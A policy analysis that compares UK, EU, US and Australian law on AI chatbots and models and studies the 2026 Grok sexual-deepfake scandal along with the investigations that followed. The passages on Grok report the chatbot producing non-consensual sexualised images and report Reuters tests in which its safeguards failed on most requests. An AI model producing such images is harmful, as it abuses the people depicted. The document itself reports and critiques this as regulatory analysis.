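| Text only, one user at a time, no web search | Outside |
| Gives live results from the web | Search service |
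| Has group chats where several users talk to the chatbot together | User-to-user service |
| Lets users create characters and publish them for others to talk to | User-to-user service |
| Makes pornographic images, for one user at a time | Pornography service |
| Writes erotic stories but makes no images, video or audio | Outside, unless another feature brings it in |

The duties also differ by type of service. User-to-user and search services must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and make it easy to report. A service that comes under the Act only because it makes pornography has to do little beyond checking ages. An image app that made nude pictures for one customer at a time, with no sharing or search, would have to keep children out, but these rules would not require it to stop an adult from turning a colleague's photograph into a nude image.

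Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act* notes that a service is exempt if users can communicate only by commenting on or reviewing the provider's own content. A company could perhaps display its chatbot's best pictures in a gallery and let visitors comment without running a user-to-user service.

These features have little to do with why a conversation with a lonely teenager goes wrong. The company takes on legal duties if it adds web search to find better recipes and loses them if it removes the search, even though the teenager's conversation may not change.

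The Act fits the distribution stage much better. When someone posts a chatbot's output on a social network, the network has the same duties as if a person had made it. Ofcom's example is deepfake fraud material, which it treats the same as human-made fraud material.

### Whether the duties cover the chatbot's own replies

The Act can cover a chatbot without covering much of what it writes. *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (Rei-Anderson, 2026) explains that a user-to-user service has duties about user-generated content, which must be content that another user may encounter through the service. When the fourteen-year-old talks to the chatbot alone, nobody else can encounter its replies, so they don't count as user-generated content, even if the site has a group chat elsewhere.

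The search duties are similarly limited. They concern what people may encounter in search results, so at most they apply to material the chatbot finds, not to the rest of its answer. They may not apply even to that material, because the Act defines search results as a response to a request "made by the user", and here the chatbot submits the request.

Ofcom took a broader view in its open letter, at least of characters that users create and publish, and counts any text, image or video from such a character as user-generated content. Rei-Anderson questions this, and Taylor Wessing, in *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, raises a similar doubt about chatbots that the provider controls.

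The government was asked how the Act applied to conversations in which the chatbot had not searched the web. Baroness Lloyd replied on 25 November 2025 that the Act regulates chatbots that let users share content with one another and chatbots that search live websites (Parallel Parliament, *Internet*, 2025). Her reply helps a company work out whether its service is covered, but it doesn't settle whether the Act covers answers composed without a search.

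The wording supports Rei-Anderson's argument about private conversations better than it supports Ofcom's. Ofcom's reading is easier to defend for a published character, because one user designed it and thousands of others may encounter it. A company facing a fine of 10% of its worldwide revenue would have good reason to challenge Ofcom's reading in court.

The duties would also be awkward to apply if they did cover private replies. A user-to-user service must consider how easily, quickly and widely content may spread, but a reply to one teenager doesn't spread. The Act also requires companies to consider their algorithms. Rei-Anderson counts 22 uses of "algorithm" in the Act and no definition, so it is unclear whether a language model is one.

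### The power to extend the Act

Ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) accepted in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI. It left out services that only drew on their underlying model and had no way to share content, which describes the invented chatbot. In February 2026 the UK government had promised to "move fast" and make all chatbot providers follow the illegal content duties.

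The result was section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since the Act received Royal Assent on 29 April. It lets a minister amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content or from people using AI services to commit or assist "priority offences". The section does not itself impose a duty on any chatbot company. Priority offences are crimes that companies must take active steps to prevent, and they include child sexual abuse, fraud and sharing intimate images without consent.

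Parliament defined an AI service as an internet service that can generate content with AI, even if only part of the service does so. The invented chatbot qualifies even without search or sharing features. Ministers could give its maker the same duties as a social network to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. They could also apply to it the rules on reporting CSAM and on fraudulent advertising, and let Ofcom demand information from the company and fine it. The regulations could cover foreign services with links to the UK and exempt some kinds of service. Ministers may also change the Act's definitions, which would let them address Rei-Anderson's objection about replies that nobody else can see.

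But the power concerns illegal content, and much of what could harm the fourteen-year-old is legal. Regulations could cover a chatbot that encouraged her to kill herself, because encouraging suicide is a crime, but probably not one that gradually persuaded her she needed no other friends. The Online Safety Act has separate duties to protect children from harmful but legal content, and the new section doesn't list those among the duties ministers may extend. The government has other plans for children, including the compulsory breaks for chatbot users under 18 described in MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026).

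The power also doesn't cover most of the model stage, because a file of model parameters on somebody's laptop is not an internet service. Rei-Anderson worries that extending the Act could burden sites such as Hugging Face, where developers publish downloadable models, because such sites could hardly assess every model for illegal output. Under Parliament's wording, a site that only offered downloads would probably be outside the power, but a site that also let visitors try the models in a browser could be inside it.

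Ministers do not appear to have used the power by mid-November 2026. *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing published on 8 October, describes the Act as applying to user-to-user and search services and mentions no extension to AI services. The online safety minister still described the duties in those terms on 16 November (Murray, *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026). Both Houses would have to approve a draft, so ministers could not have made the change quietly.

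The only deadline is for a progress report, which section 249 requires ministers to give Parliament by 31 December 2026 unless they lay draft regulations first.

### The chatbot offence that Parliament dropped

The same Act does not make it a crime to supply a chatbot that produces prohibited content, although some law firms have written that it does. The House of Lords did vote for such an offence on 18 March 2026.

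UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, the list of motions for the bill's return to the Lords in April, contains a proposal that would have made it an offence to "create, supply, or otherwise make available" a chatbot that produced illegal content, or that showed a user under 18 content harmful to children. Companies would also have committed an offence by failing to assess or reduce the risks properly. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison. Anyone a chatbot had seriously harmed, or was about to seriously harm, could have asked a court for an order against the provider.

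This would have gone further than section 248. It covered some legal content shown to children, and the word "create" could have made a developer liable even if another company ran the chatbot.

It was also badly drafted in places. Read literally, one paragraph required the makers of companion chatbots to ensure that the chatbot's language presented the relationship as "exclusive of other relationships", which is presumably the opposite of what its supporters wanted. Developers cannot guarantee that a chatbot will never produce illegal content, so nearly all of them would have relied on the defence of having taken reasonable steps.

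MPs rejected the offence on 14 April, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*. They offered the progress report instead. Two days later Baroness Kidron, the independent peer who had led the campaign, asked the Lords to insist on the offence. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Hanson replied for the government that both sides wanted to protect children and disagreed only about the most effective and enforceable way to do so. Kidron objected that chatbots were already grooming and coercing children, and that the promised regulations would offer neither enforcement nor redress.

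She was only partly right about the regulations. Section 248 expressly allows them to give Ofcom enforcement powers, including the power to fine. But it contains no provision letting a parent take a chatbot company to court, and Ofcom doesn't settle individual complaints.

The Lords voted 121 to 115 against insisting on the offence, according to the record of the vote, UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The offence was dropped, and the requirement for a progress report, which MPs had offered, became section 249.

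Confusion about the offence continued after the vote. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* and a commentary by Wiggin both wrongly list it among the Act's provisions. On 11 June, six weeks after the bill had become law without the offence, RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) still described it as a proposal on its way to the Commons.

The Act does apply some criminal law to AI models themselves. The UK government's fact sheet on CSAM, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes a new offence covering AI models optimised to create CSAM. MPs also argued that another of the bill's measures, together with the illegal content duties, effectively banned nudification tools, which turn photographs of clothed people into nudes.

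Tools built for a criminal purpose are easier to regulate than general models, though. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a UK approach that governs AI where people use it and had not yet regulated frontier development. The 2026 Act does not require the developer of a general model to test it before release.

### The EU: one law for platforms, another for models

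The EU regulates services and models under separate laws. The Digital Services Act mainly covers companies that carry or store information for other people. Its heavier duties fall on online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, and on search engines. The invented chatbot, in its first form, is neither. Lawyers can argue about whether storing users' conversations makes it a hosting service, but hosting services have lighter duties, such as providing a way to report illegal content.

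A chatbot that can search the web may also count as a search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format, which could include a chatbot's paragraph. OpenAI counted about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold of 45 million for the strictest duties. The European Commission was then considering whether to designate it as a very large search engine.

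Designation brings duties that fit these harms unusually well. A very large platform or search engine must assess the risks its service creates for minors, people's mental well-being and victims of gender-based violence, as well as the risk that it spreads illegal content, including fraud. It must then reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. How much of the chatbot belongs to the search engine is still debatable, particularly when the chatbot answers without searching.

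The AI Act instead places duties on model developers. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-weight models can be exempt from some of the documentation duties. None of these duties requires a developer to check whether its model will alter photos of people to make them appear nude.

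That kind of duty applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer must test it, including by attacking its safeguards, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A model that produces convincing nude images can be trained with far less computing, so the developers whose models are most likely to power a nudification app have the fewest duties under the law.

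The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter makes them assess four risks in every case:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks from CSAM, from intimate images made or shared without consent, and to public mental health. The mental health example could cover a chatbot's effect on teenagers, although the Code has no separate category for minors. Fraud isn't named. The Code describes harmful manipulation as distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, so that category is hard to apply to a cloned voice that persuades one grandfather to empty his savings account.

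A developer could resist the Commission even on sexual images. The AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and making a fake nude does not need an advanced model. The Commission could reply that an advanced model makes the ability available to hundreds of millions of people. This is a respectable argument because the Act's definition mentions reach, but the Commission would have an easier time with the four named risks.

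The Code is voluntary. Developers who refuse to sign, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Under the Act as adopted, the AI Office has since 2 August 2026 been able to use its enforcement powers, including the power to make a developer reduce a risk. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The office can use these powers on the invented chatbot's model if it is general-purpose, but can pursue systemic risks only if the model passes the higher threshold.

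The AI Act has fewer rules for chatbots as products. It requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI system, and since February 2025 it has banned systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or by exploiting weaknesses due to age. National authorities enforce most of these rules, but the AI Office supervises products whose maker also developed the model. In 2026 the EU's governments and the European Parliament each backed adding a ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent. That ban would apply whether or not the underlying model met the systemic risk threshold.

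### The US: a general ban and a disputed immunity

The federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which the FTC enforces, covers nearly every business that sells to consumers. It therefore applies to every version of the hypothetical chatbot, including the first, whether or not the chatbot searches the web. The difficulty is proving that the company violated the ban.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The FTC would have a strong deception case if a company advertised its chatbot as safe for teenagers while its own tests showed that it often encouraged self-harm. If the company had promised nothing, the FTC would probably have to show unfairness, which means substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A general chatbot has many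 satisfied users, and the company would argue that the benefits to them outweigh the injury.

The ban's reach is less clear when a company's customers misuse its product against others. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, an AI writing service that could turn a few words into a detailed fake review, on the theory that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive people. The commission set aside its own order in December 2025, citing the Trump administration's policy on AI. The law on unfair and deceptive practices had not changed, so whether the FTC applies this theory, which could be useful against tools for fraud, depends a good deal on who runs the agency.

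Companies may also claim immunity under Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information somebody else provided. For example, it protects a social network when a user posts a defamatory message. Whether it protects a chatbot company depends on who provided the chatbot's words.

The company's best argument is that the model rearranges other people's writing at the user's request, much as a search engine displays extracts from websites. But the statute denies immunity to anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, and a chatbot composes sentences that no third party wrote, using a model that the company trained and instructed. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), a federal appeals court refused immunity to a website that sold confidential telephone records gathered by outside researchers,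 because the website had helped to develop the unlawful content by paying for it. A company that builds the model that writes the content seems more involved in developing it than Accusearch was.

During a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside section 230's protection. His remark was not a ruling, so the question remains unsettled. The answer may also vary within one conversation. The hypothetical chatbot's maker has a better claim to immunity when the chatbot quotes a web page word for word than when it composes advice for the fourteen-year-old.

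States have filled part of the gap. Their attorneys general can enforce state consumer laws, and some legislatures have written rules for chatbots. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since 1 January 2026, defines them partly by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. Adding memory could therefore bring the invented chatbot under California's law, while in the UK web search affects whether the law applies and memory does not. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a procedure for responding when users talk about suicide.

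Another California law requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of at least a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Image abuse and fraud usually harm people one at a time, so even a fraud that cost victims a billion dollars in total might not count as a single incident.

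In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a court may block one if the department sues.

### Australia: codes for services and model distributors

Australia's Online Safety Act comes closest to covering the hypothetical chatbot as it stands. Its residual category, "designated internet services", includes most websites and apps that no other category covers. A chatbot can fall into it without offering search, sharing or pornography. Industry bodies draft codes for each type of service, and the eSafety Commissioner can impose a binding standard if a draft isn't good enough.

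eSafety did this for designated internet services, and the standard took effect in December 2024. It has specific duties for generative AI services with a real risk of producing the most serious kinds of material, such as CSAM and material that promotes terrorism. These services have to assess the risk and build in safeguards. The company behind the invented chatbot would first have to work out how likely its product was to generate such material. A text-only chatbot with strong safeguards might have few further duties, while an image generator would probably have more. Separate codes deal with chatbots that search the web and with children's access to sexual or self-harm material.

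Unusually, the standard also applies to platforms that distribute models. In November 2025 eSafety announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about compliance. The new terms require people who upload models to take steps to prevent the models from being misused to make CSAM or material that promotes terrorism. A regulator can therefore have some influence over open-weight models without finding every developer, but it can do nothing about copies that people have already downloaded.

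The standard's weakness is in the kinds of material it covers. It concentrates on content that is illegal or restricted in itself, and a fake nude of an adult may look like any lawful nude. The fake is abusive because the person shown did not consent, which a filter cannot detect. eSafety can order its removal, but only after somebody has made it and posted or threatened to post it. Other Australian regulators are largely responsible for fraud.

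The laws that govern online services and AI models leave the following main gaps at each stage. Banking, telecoms and data protection laws may cover some of them.

| System | Model stage | Service stage | Distribution stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | General models have no testing duty; the new offence covers models optimised for CSAM | One-to-one chatbots without search or pornography; perhaps the private replies of chatbots that are covered | Scam calls and payments |
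| EU | Models below the systemic risk threshold have no duty to assess these harms; above it, fraud is not a named risk | Chatbots that are neither platforms nor search engines escape most Digital Services Act duties | Private messages fall outside the duties on public platforms |
| US | No general federal testing duty; California's frontier law covers only catastrophic risks | No general duty to prevent harm; the FTC must prove unfairness or deception, and state rules vary | Section 230 protects platforms from most claims over users' posts, though a federal law requires removal of intimate images |
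| Australia | Developers who neither run a service nor distribute models there; copies already downloaded | Fake nudes of adults fit poorly into the standard's categories; fraud is largely outside it | Scams, which eSafety does not police |

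## Sexual deepfakes and the Grok investigations

In early December 2026, almost eleven months after Ofcom opened its investigation, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had reached a decision on Grok. The case should have been easy, because the model, the chatbot and the social network had one owner, so investigators knew whom to ask about every stage.

### What Grok produced

*EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) reports that the abuse followed the launch of Grok's picture-editing feature in late December 2025. Anyone on X could reply to a woman's photograph, tag the Grok account and ask it to put her in a bikini. Grok then posted the result publicly under the original photograph. A single reply therefore covered both the service stage and the distribution stage, because the abuser did not have to find an app, upload anything or choose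 where to share the picture.

Elon Musk, who controls X and xAI, drew attention to the feature by sharing a Grok picture of an undressed woman superimposed on a SpaceX rocket. The New York Times counted about 4.4 million images from Grok over roughly the next week, up from about 311,000 over roughly the week before. It estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

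The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave a higher estimate of about 3 million sexualised images over eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that the Grok account posted in that period, about 65% of which it judged to be sexualised.

Later accounts have changed both figures. Euronews (2026) reported millions of "non-consensual sexually explicit images", but the researchers had counted people in swimwear and had not looked at the prompts, so they could not tell who had consented. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes the estimate for children as "at least" 23,000 images of CSAM. That estimate rests on 101 pictures in the sample, so sampling error alone means the true total could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.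 Also, not every sexualised picture of a child is legally CSAM. Australia's eSafety Commissioner said in January that the pictures of children it had reviewed so far did not meet its threshold for the most serious material.

The number of illegal images could therefore be well below 3 million and still be very large. It could also be higher, because both counts covered only what Grok posted publicly on X. Images made in the standalone Grok app left no public trace.

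Outsiders depend on X for the data to make such counts. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*, the Commission fined the company €120 million at the end of 2025, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

### What X changed

X at first blamed the people writing the prompts. On 9 January 2026 it began letting only paying subscribers request images from the Grok account, though the standalone app was still free. The British prime minister's office condemned the change as turning the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. About five days later X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for anyone, including subscribers, and that it would block such pictures in countries where they were illegal.

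The change reduced the number of sexualised images on X, but the chatbot still produced them. Nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other to Grok and asked for sexualised versions, often warning that the person shown had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, a fall that could be due to chance. The reporters wrote their own prompts, so the tests don't show how often ordinary users succeeded, but they are enough to show that the safeguard failed most of the time.

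### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation a week later. Its questions all concerned X as a platform where people see images. Ofcom wanted to know whether X had assessed the risk of these images spreading there, had done enough to reduce that risk, and had taken the images down quickly once it knew about them.

The criminal law had a similar emphasis at the time. Sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent was already an offence, and so was possessing one of a child, real or generated. But creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone to create one, became an offence only on 6 February (as Ofcom noted in its update of 3 February), after the worst of the Grok episode was over.

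In the same update, Ofcom explained why xAI was harder to pursue. The Online Safety Act covered a picture that the Grok account posted on X, but generally not the same picture delivered to one person in the standalone app, so Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there. It was still demanding answers from xAI and was considering a case over age checks for pornography, which would not protect the adult women in the pictures.

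On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the investigation. After it found the fault in X's age gate for pornography and X fixed it, Ofcom stopped investigating whether X had met its duties to assess and reduce risks to children from legal but harmful content. It made no finding on whether X had broken those duties and kept the option of investigating them again. The investigation still covers X's compliance with its duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse and CSAM.

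This was probably a sensible trade, because the dropped part had already led to a fix and the remaining part is why the public heard of the case. But reaching this point took nine months, and Ofcom had not yet made even a provisional decision. The investigation was still open on 2 December, and Ofcom has said it aims to publish another update before the end of the year.

### The other investigations

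The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, is running the widest British inquiry, though it is neither an online safety regulator nor a model evaluator. Its investigation, announced on 3 February, covers X and xAI, and both the development and deployment of Grok. The ICO is asking whether the companies used personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

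The ICO can investigate cases that Ofcom cannot, because a photograph of an identifiable woman is personal data no matter how many people see the edited version. But the law it enforces was not written to address sexual abuse, so the ICO will have to describe the harm as a misuse of data. It does not appear to have announced an outcome by early December.

Ireland has a similar arrangement because X's European company is in Dublin. The Irish Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into that company on 17 February under the EU's data protection law. Ireland's online safety regulator has a smaller role because the European Commission supervises platforms as large as X under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission opened its case over Grok on 26 January.

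That case was still pending on 3 December, when Vergnolle described the three annual risk reports that X had published, as the Act requires. None of them mentioned Grok as a risk. One described CSAM as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on X a "low risk item". The sections on protecting minors dealt mostly with age checks and children's access to X, so they were of little use to children whose photographs had been uploaded by someone else.

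Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between X and Grok, which X might argue is a separate product from a separate company. She found that Grok comes in three variants, each of which is either part of X's service or a related system that X should have assessed. She wants the Commission to rule that a platform cannot leave an integrated service out of its report. That seems right, at least for the Grok account that replies to posts on X, but the argument is harder to make for the standalone app, which people can use without opening X.

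Other countries moved faster. On 2 January, India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed a day later. Both restored access within about three weeks, after X gave assurances. A block puts immediate pressure on a company, but it also cuts off everyone who uses the chatbot for other things, and it does not show why the safeguards failed. By early January, Australia's eSafety was assessing complaints from individual victims and had asked X about its safeguards.

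In the US, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January and two days later demanded that it stop creating and distributing the images. The Federal Trade Commission does not appear to have announced anything comparable in those weeks. Private lawsuits have addressed model development more than most regulators have. Vergnolle cites accusations that xAI trained Grok on CSAM and did not use "industry-standard guardrails". These accusations are unproven, but a court can make a company hand over its training records.

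The table below divides the investigations by stage. The regulators have not published their questions, so the last column is inferred from the scope each regulator announced.

| Body | Model | Service | Spread on X | Evidence that others also need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | No | Grok on X only | Yes | X's risk assessments, image counts and removal records (European Commission) |
| ICO | Yes, including development | Yes, X and xAI | Partly, as use of personal data | Safeguards and data records (Irish Data Protection Commission) |
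| European Commission | No, under the Digital Services Act | Grok as part of X | Yes | X's risk assessments, image counts and removal records (Ofcom) |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | Partly, as use of personal data | Yes, through X's Irish company | Yes, as use of personal data | Safeguards and data records (ICO) |
| eSafety | No | Yes, asked about safeguards | Yes, including individual complaints | Safeguards (all of the above) |
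| California attorney general | Possibly, through xAI | Yes | Yes | Safeguards and image counts (all of the above) |
| Indonesian and Malaysian authorities | No | Blocked it | No | X's account of its new safeguards |

Nearly every authority investigating Grok needs to know what safeguards were in place on a given day in early January and how many requests got past them. X and xAI are answering these questions for several authorities under several laws, and no single authority is likely to see all the answers. Some duplication is useful, because a company can get into trouble for giving UK and EU regulators different figures. But investigators also spend time separately collecting facts they ought to share.

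### Whether anybody tested the image model

No evaluator appears to have published a test of Grok's image model, before its release or since. An unpublished test is possible but unlikely, given what is known of the evaluators' work. When the UK institute described its criminal misuse tests, they had used only text. The American centre's agreement with xAI dates from May 2026, four months after the scandal, and concerns national security. The EU's AI Office could not use its enforcement powers until August.

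In an afternoon, a team with a few dozen photographs of consenting adults could have found a failure rate like the one Reuters found. xAI could have run the same test. Testing with pictures of children is legally riskier, because a tester who succeeds may commit an offence. According to internal documents reported by the Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle, xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of that year.

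Still, a test of the model alone would have missed much of what went wrong. The decision to let strangers edit each other's photographs in public replies came at the service stage, and it made a weak safeguard far more harmful than it would have been in a private app. An evaluator who tested the model in the autumn might never have seen that feature.

Two laws required X to assess the button's risks before launching it. The Online Safety Act required it to reassess risk before making a significant change, and the Digital Services Act required it to assess features likely to have a critical effect on risk before launching them. Neither law requires an outsider to check the assessment before launch. A company that never wrote one, or wrote a bad one, may hear from the regulator only after the harm has happened.

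### A ban on making the images

Several governments have since written rules that cover making these images as well as sharing them. The UK now punishes anyone who makes or requests an intimate image of an adult without consent. If the colleague in the invented case found out about the image, she could report the man to the police for making it, even if he had never shared it.

The British government also set out to ban nudification tools themselves. MPs treated a measure in what became the Crime and Policing Act 2026 as that ban, but in July The Next Web still described the UK ban as planned for the end of the year, possibly because an offence can take effect months after the Act that contains it becomes law. A ban on tools designed to undress people also may not cover a general chatbot that will do it on request, since most prosecutors would find it hard to show that xAI designed Grok for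 that purpose.

The EU's ban deals with this problem directly. It applies from 2 December 2026, and Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reproduces its text. A company may not put an AI system on the market that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel clause covers CSAM. The ban applies to a company in either of two situations:

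- making such material is the system's intended purpose
- such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse

The second would cover a chatbot like Grok as it behaved in January. It also makes the law depend on the kind of evidence evaluators produce. Somebody has to show that the outcome is reproducible, by trying it repeatedly, and that the safeguards are inadequate, by comparing them with what other developers do.

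The preamble to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists safeguards a company might use, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filters, usage restrictions and detecting abusive users. The first two belong to the model stage and the others to the service. The measures count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely. The meaning of "sufficiently" is open to dispute. The Commission's guidelines might clarify it, but they were still drafts when the ban began, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) gives 8 January 2027 as the closing date for comments.

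The ban's wording leaves out much of what Grok did. Its preamble excludes partly nude pictures in which intimate parts are not visible and nobody is engaged in sexually explicit activity. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover a picture in which Grok put a woman in a bikini, in an ordinary pose, although such cases helped to inspire it. English law is broader because it treats breasts, buttocks and genitals as exposed when only underwear covers them. The number of images that a regulator could call illegal, among the 3 million estimated by the campaign group, therefore varies by country, and nobody has published a count using either definition.

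Responsibility for enforcing the EU ban depends on who made the system. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) predicts that Ireland's AI Office, then five months old, will lead enforcement because so many technology companies have their European headquarters there. This is probably wrong for the largest companies. The amended law gives the EU's own AI Office exclusive responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group, and gives the Commission responsibility for AI systems embedded in very large platforms. Grok on X fits both descriptions. National offices remain responsible for most small nudification apps.

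Putting Grok's model, service and platform under one institution may not solve the problem of divided investigations described above. The preamble makes the platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act the starting point for examining an embedded AI system, but X's assessments did not cover Grok. The preamble also allows officials to use information gathered under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so the Commission may have to ask X for the same records twice.

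Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed the new ban when it had not yet enforced its existing law. Her argument is strong for X, which the Digital Services Act already required to assess risks and adopt safeguards. It is weaker for a small website that generates fake nude images of people but hosts no content, because the Act's heavier duties never applied to such sites.

### Forty-eight hours to remove an image

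Newer rules set deadlines for removing images once they are public. The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made images that could pass for real. It also gave platforms a year to set up a way for victims to request removal. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours after receiving a valid request to take the image down and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

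The FTC enforces this part of the Act. Failing to remove an image counts as breaking an FTC rule, so the agency can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, even for a company's first failure. Civil liberties groups object that platforms facing a two-day deadline will remove lawful pictures rather than check each complaint, and that the Act gives the person who posted a picture no right to contest its removal. That risk is real, but with this kind of image, wrongly removing a picture usually does less harm than wrongly refusing to remove one.

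The Act would have done little about Grok in January even if its deadline had already passed. It covers platforms where the public shares content, so it probably doesn't cover a standalone app that returns a picture to one user. Its definition of an intimate image also requires nudity or sexual conduct, which again excludes the bikini images.

British ministers announced their own 48-hour deadline in February 2026. Digital Watch describes a plan in which a victim would report an image once and every platform would then remove it and block new uploads of it. This relies on hash-matching, in which software reduces a known image to a short code, or hash, and compares it with the hashes of new uploads. A good hash still matches after the image is cropped or resized, but it does not match a new picture of the same woman, which a user with a nudification app can make in seconds. On 9 September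 Ofcom told companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

Removal also cannot keep up with production at January's scale. Grok's account posted an average of about 273,000 sexualised images a day (3 million over 11 days). In the 48 hours a platform has to remove one picture, the account would have posted about 545,000 more. Each victim would have had to find and report her own picture. Deadlines are most useful for a victim with one abuser and a handful of images, like the colleague in the invented case, and they would help her whether the images came from Grok, a small app or a camera.

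### Models that anyone can download

If the man who made the picture of his colleague had run an open-weight model on his own computer, Ofcom would have had no service to investigate. The EU ban on using such systems probably would not have applied to him either, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity. The police could have acted only if someone had reported him.

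There are fewer people to deal with further up the supply chain for sexual deepfake videos. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), which maps how open-weight models reach abusers, counts tens of developers and tens of sites that distribute models, then thousands of people who modify them, hundreds of apps and millions of users. It also finds that a small number of models, including the Wan 2.x family from the Chinese company Alibaba, account for a disproportionate share of sexual AI video online. People distribute modified versions of these models largely through a few sites, such as Civitai.

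A public body with limited staff would do better to start with developers and distribution sites than with users. A developer can leave sexual material out of the training data before release, though other people may train it back in. A distribution site can refuse to host models modified in this way. Pressure on such sites has worked before. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how Civitai banned models made to imitate real people after payment companies pressured it. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where they were still available in July 2025.

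A year later, the problem at Hugging Face extended beyond storage to the Spaces it hosts, which are small web apps where visitors can try a model without installing anything. For AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), researchers examined popular Spaces and set up some of their own to see what people asked for. Of the requests they monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those, or about 61% of all monitored requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. They put the share that targeted a minor at 6.7%.

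These figures describe people who found an open image tool, not Hugging Face users in general. Bouchaud and Semenzin add in their report that a language model did part of the grading and that they left out private and restricted Spaces. Their audit of safeguards is harder to dismiss. A 30 July letter to Hugging Face's chief executive, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), cites their review of nearly 500 Spaces. Of these, 3% showed evidence of checking finished pictures, and none checked the prompts or photographs users submitted. Hugging Face's rules ban sexual images made without consent.

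The Next Web argues that bans on nudification apps miss this because they target a named, downloadable product while the underlying model stays online. That is only partly true of the EU's ban. A Space has an interface and generates pictures for visitors, so it looks like an AI system, and the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices. The preamble also mentions open-source releases in explaining which corrective measures are reasonable. The ban is harder to apply to a file of model parameters alone, because the Act distinguishes models from systems.

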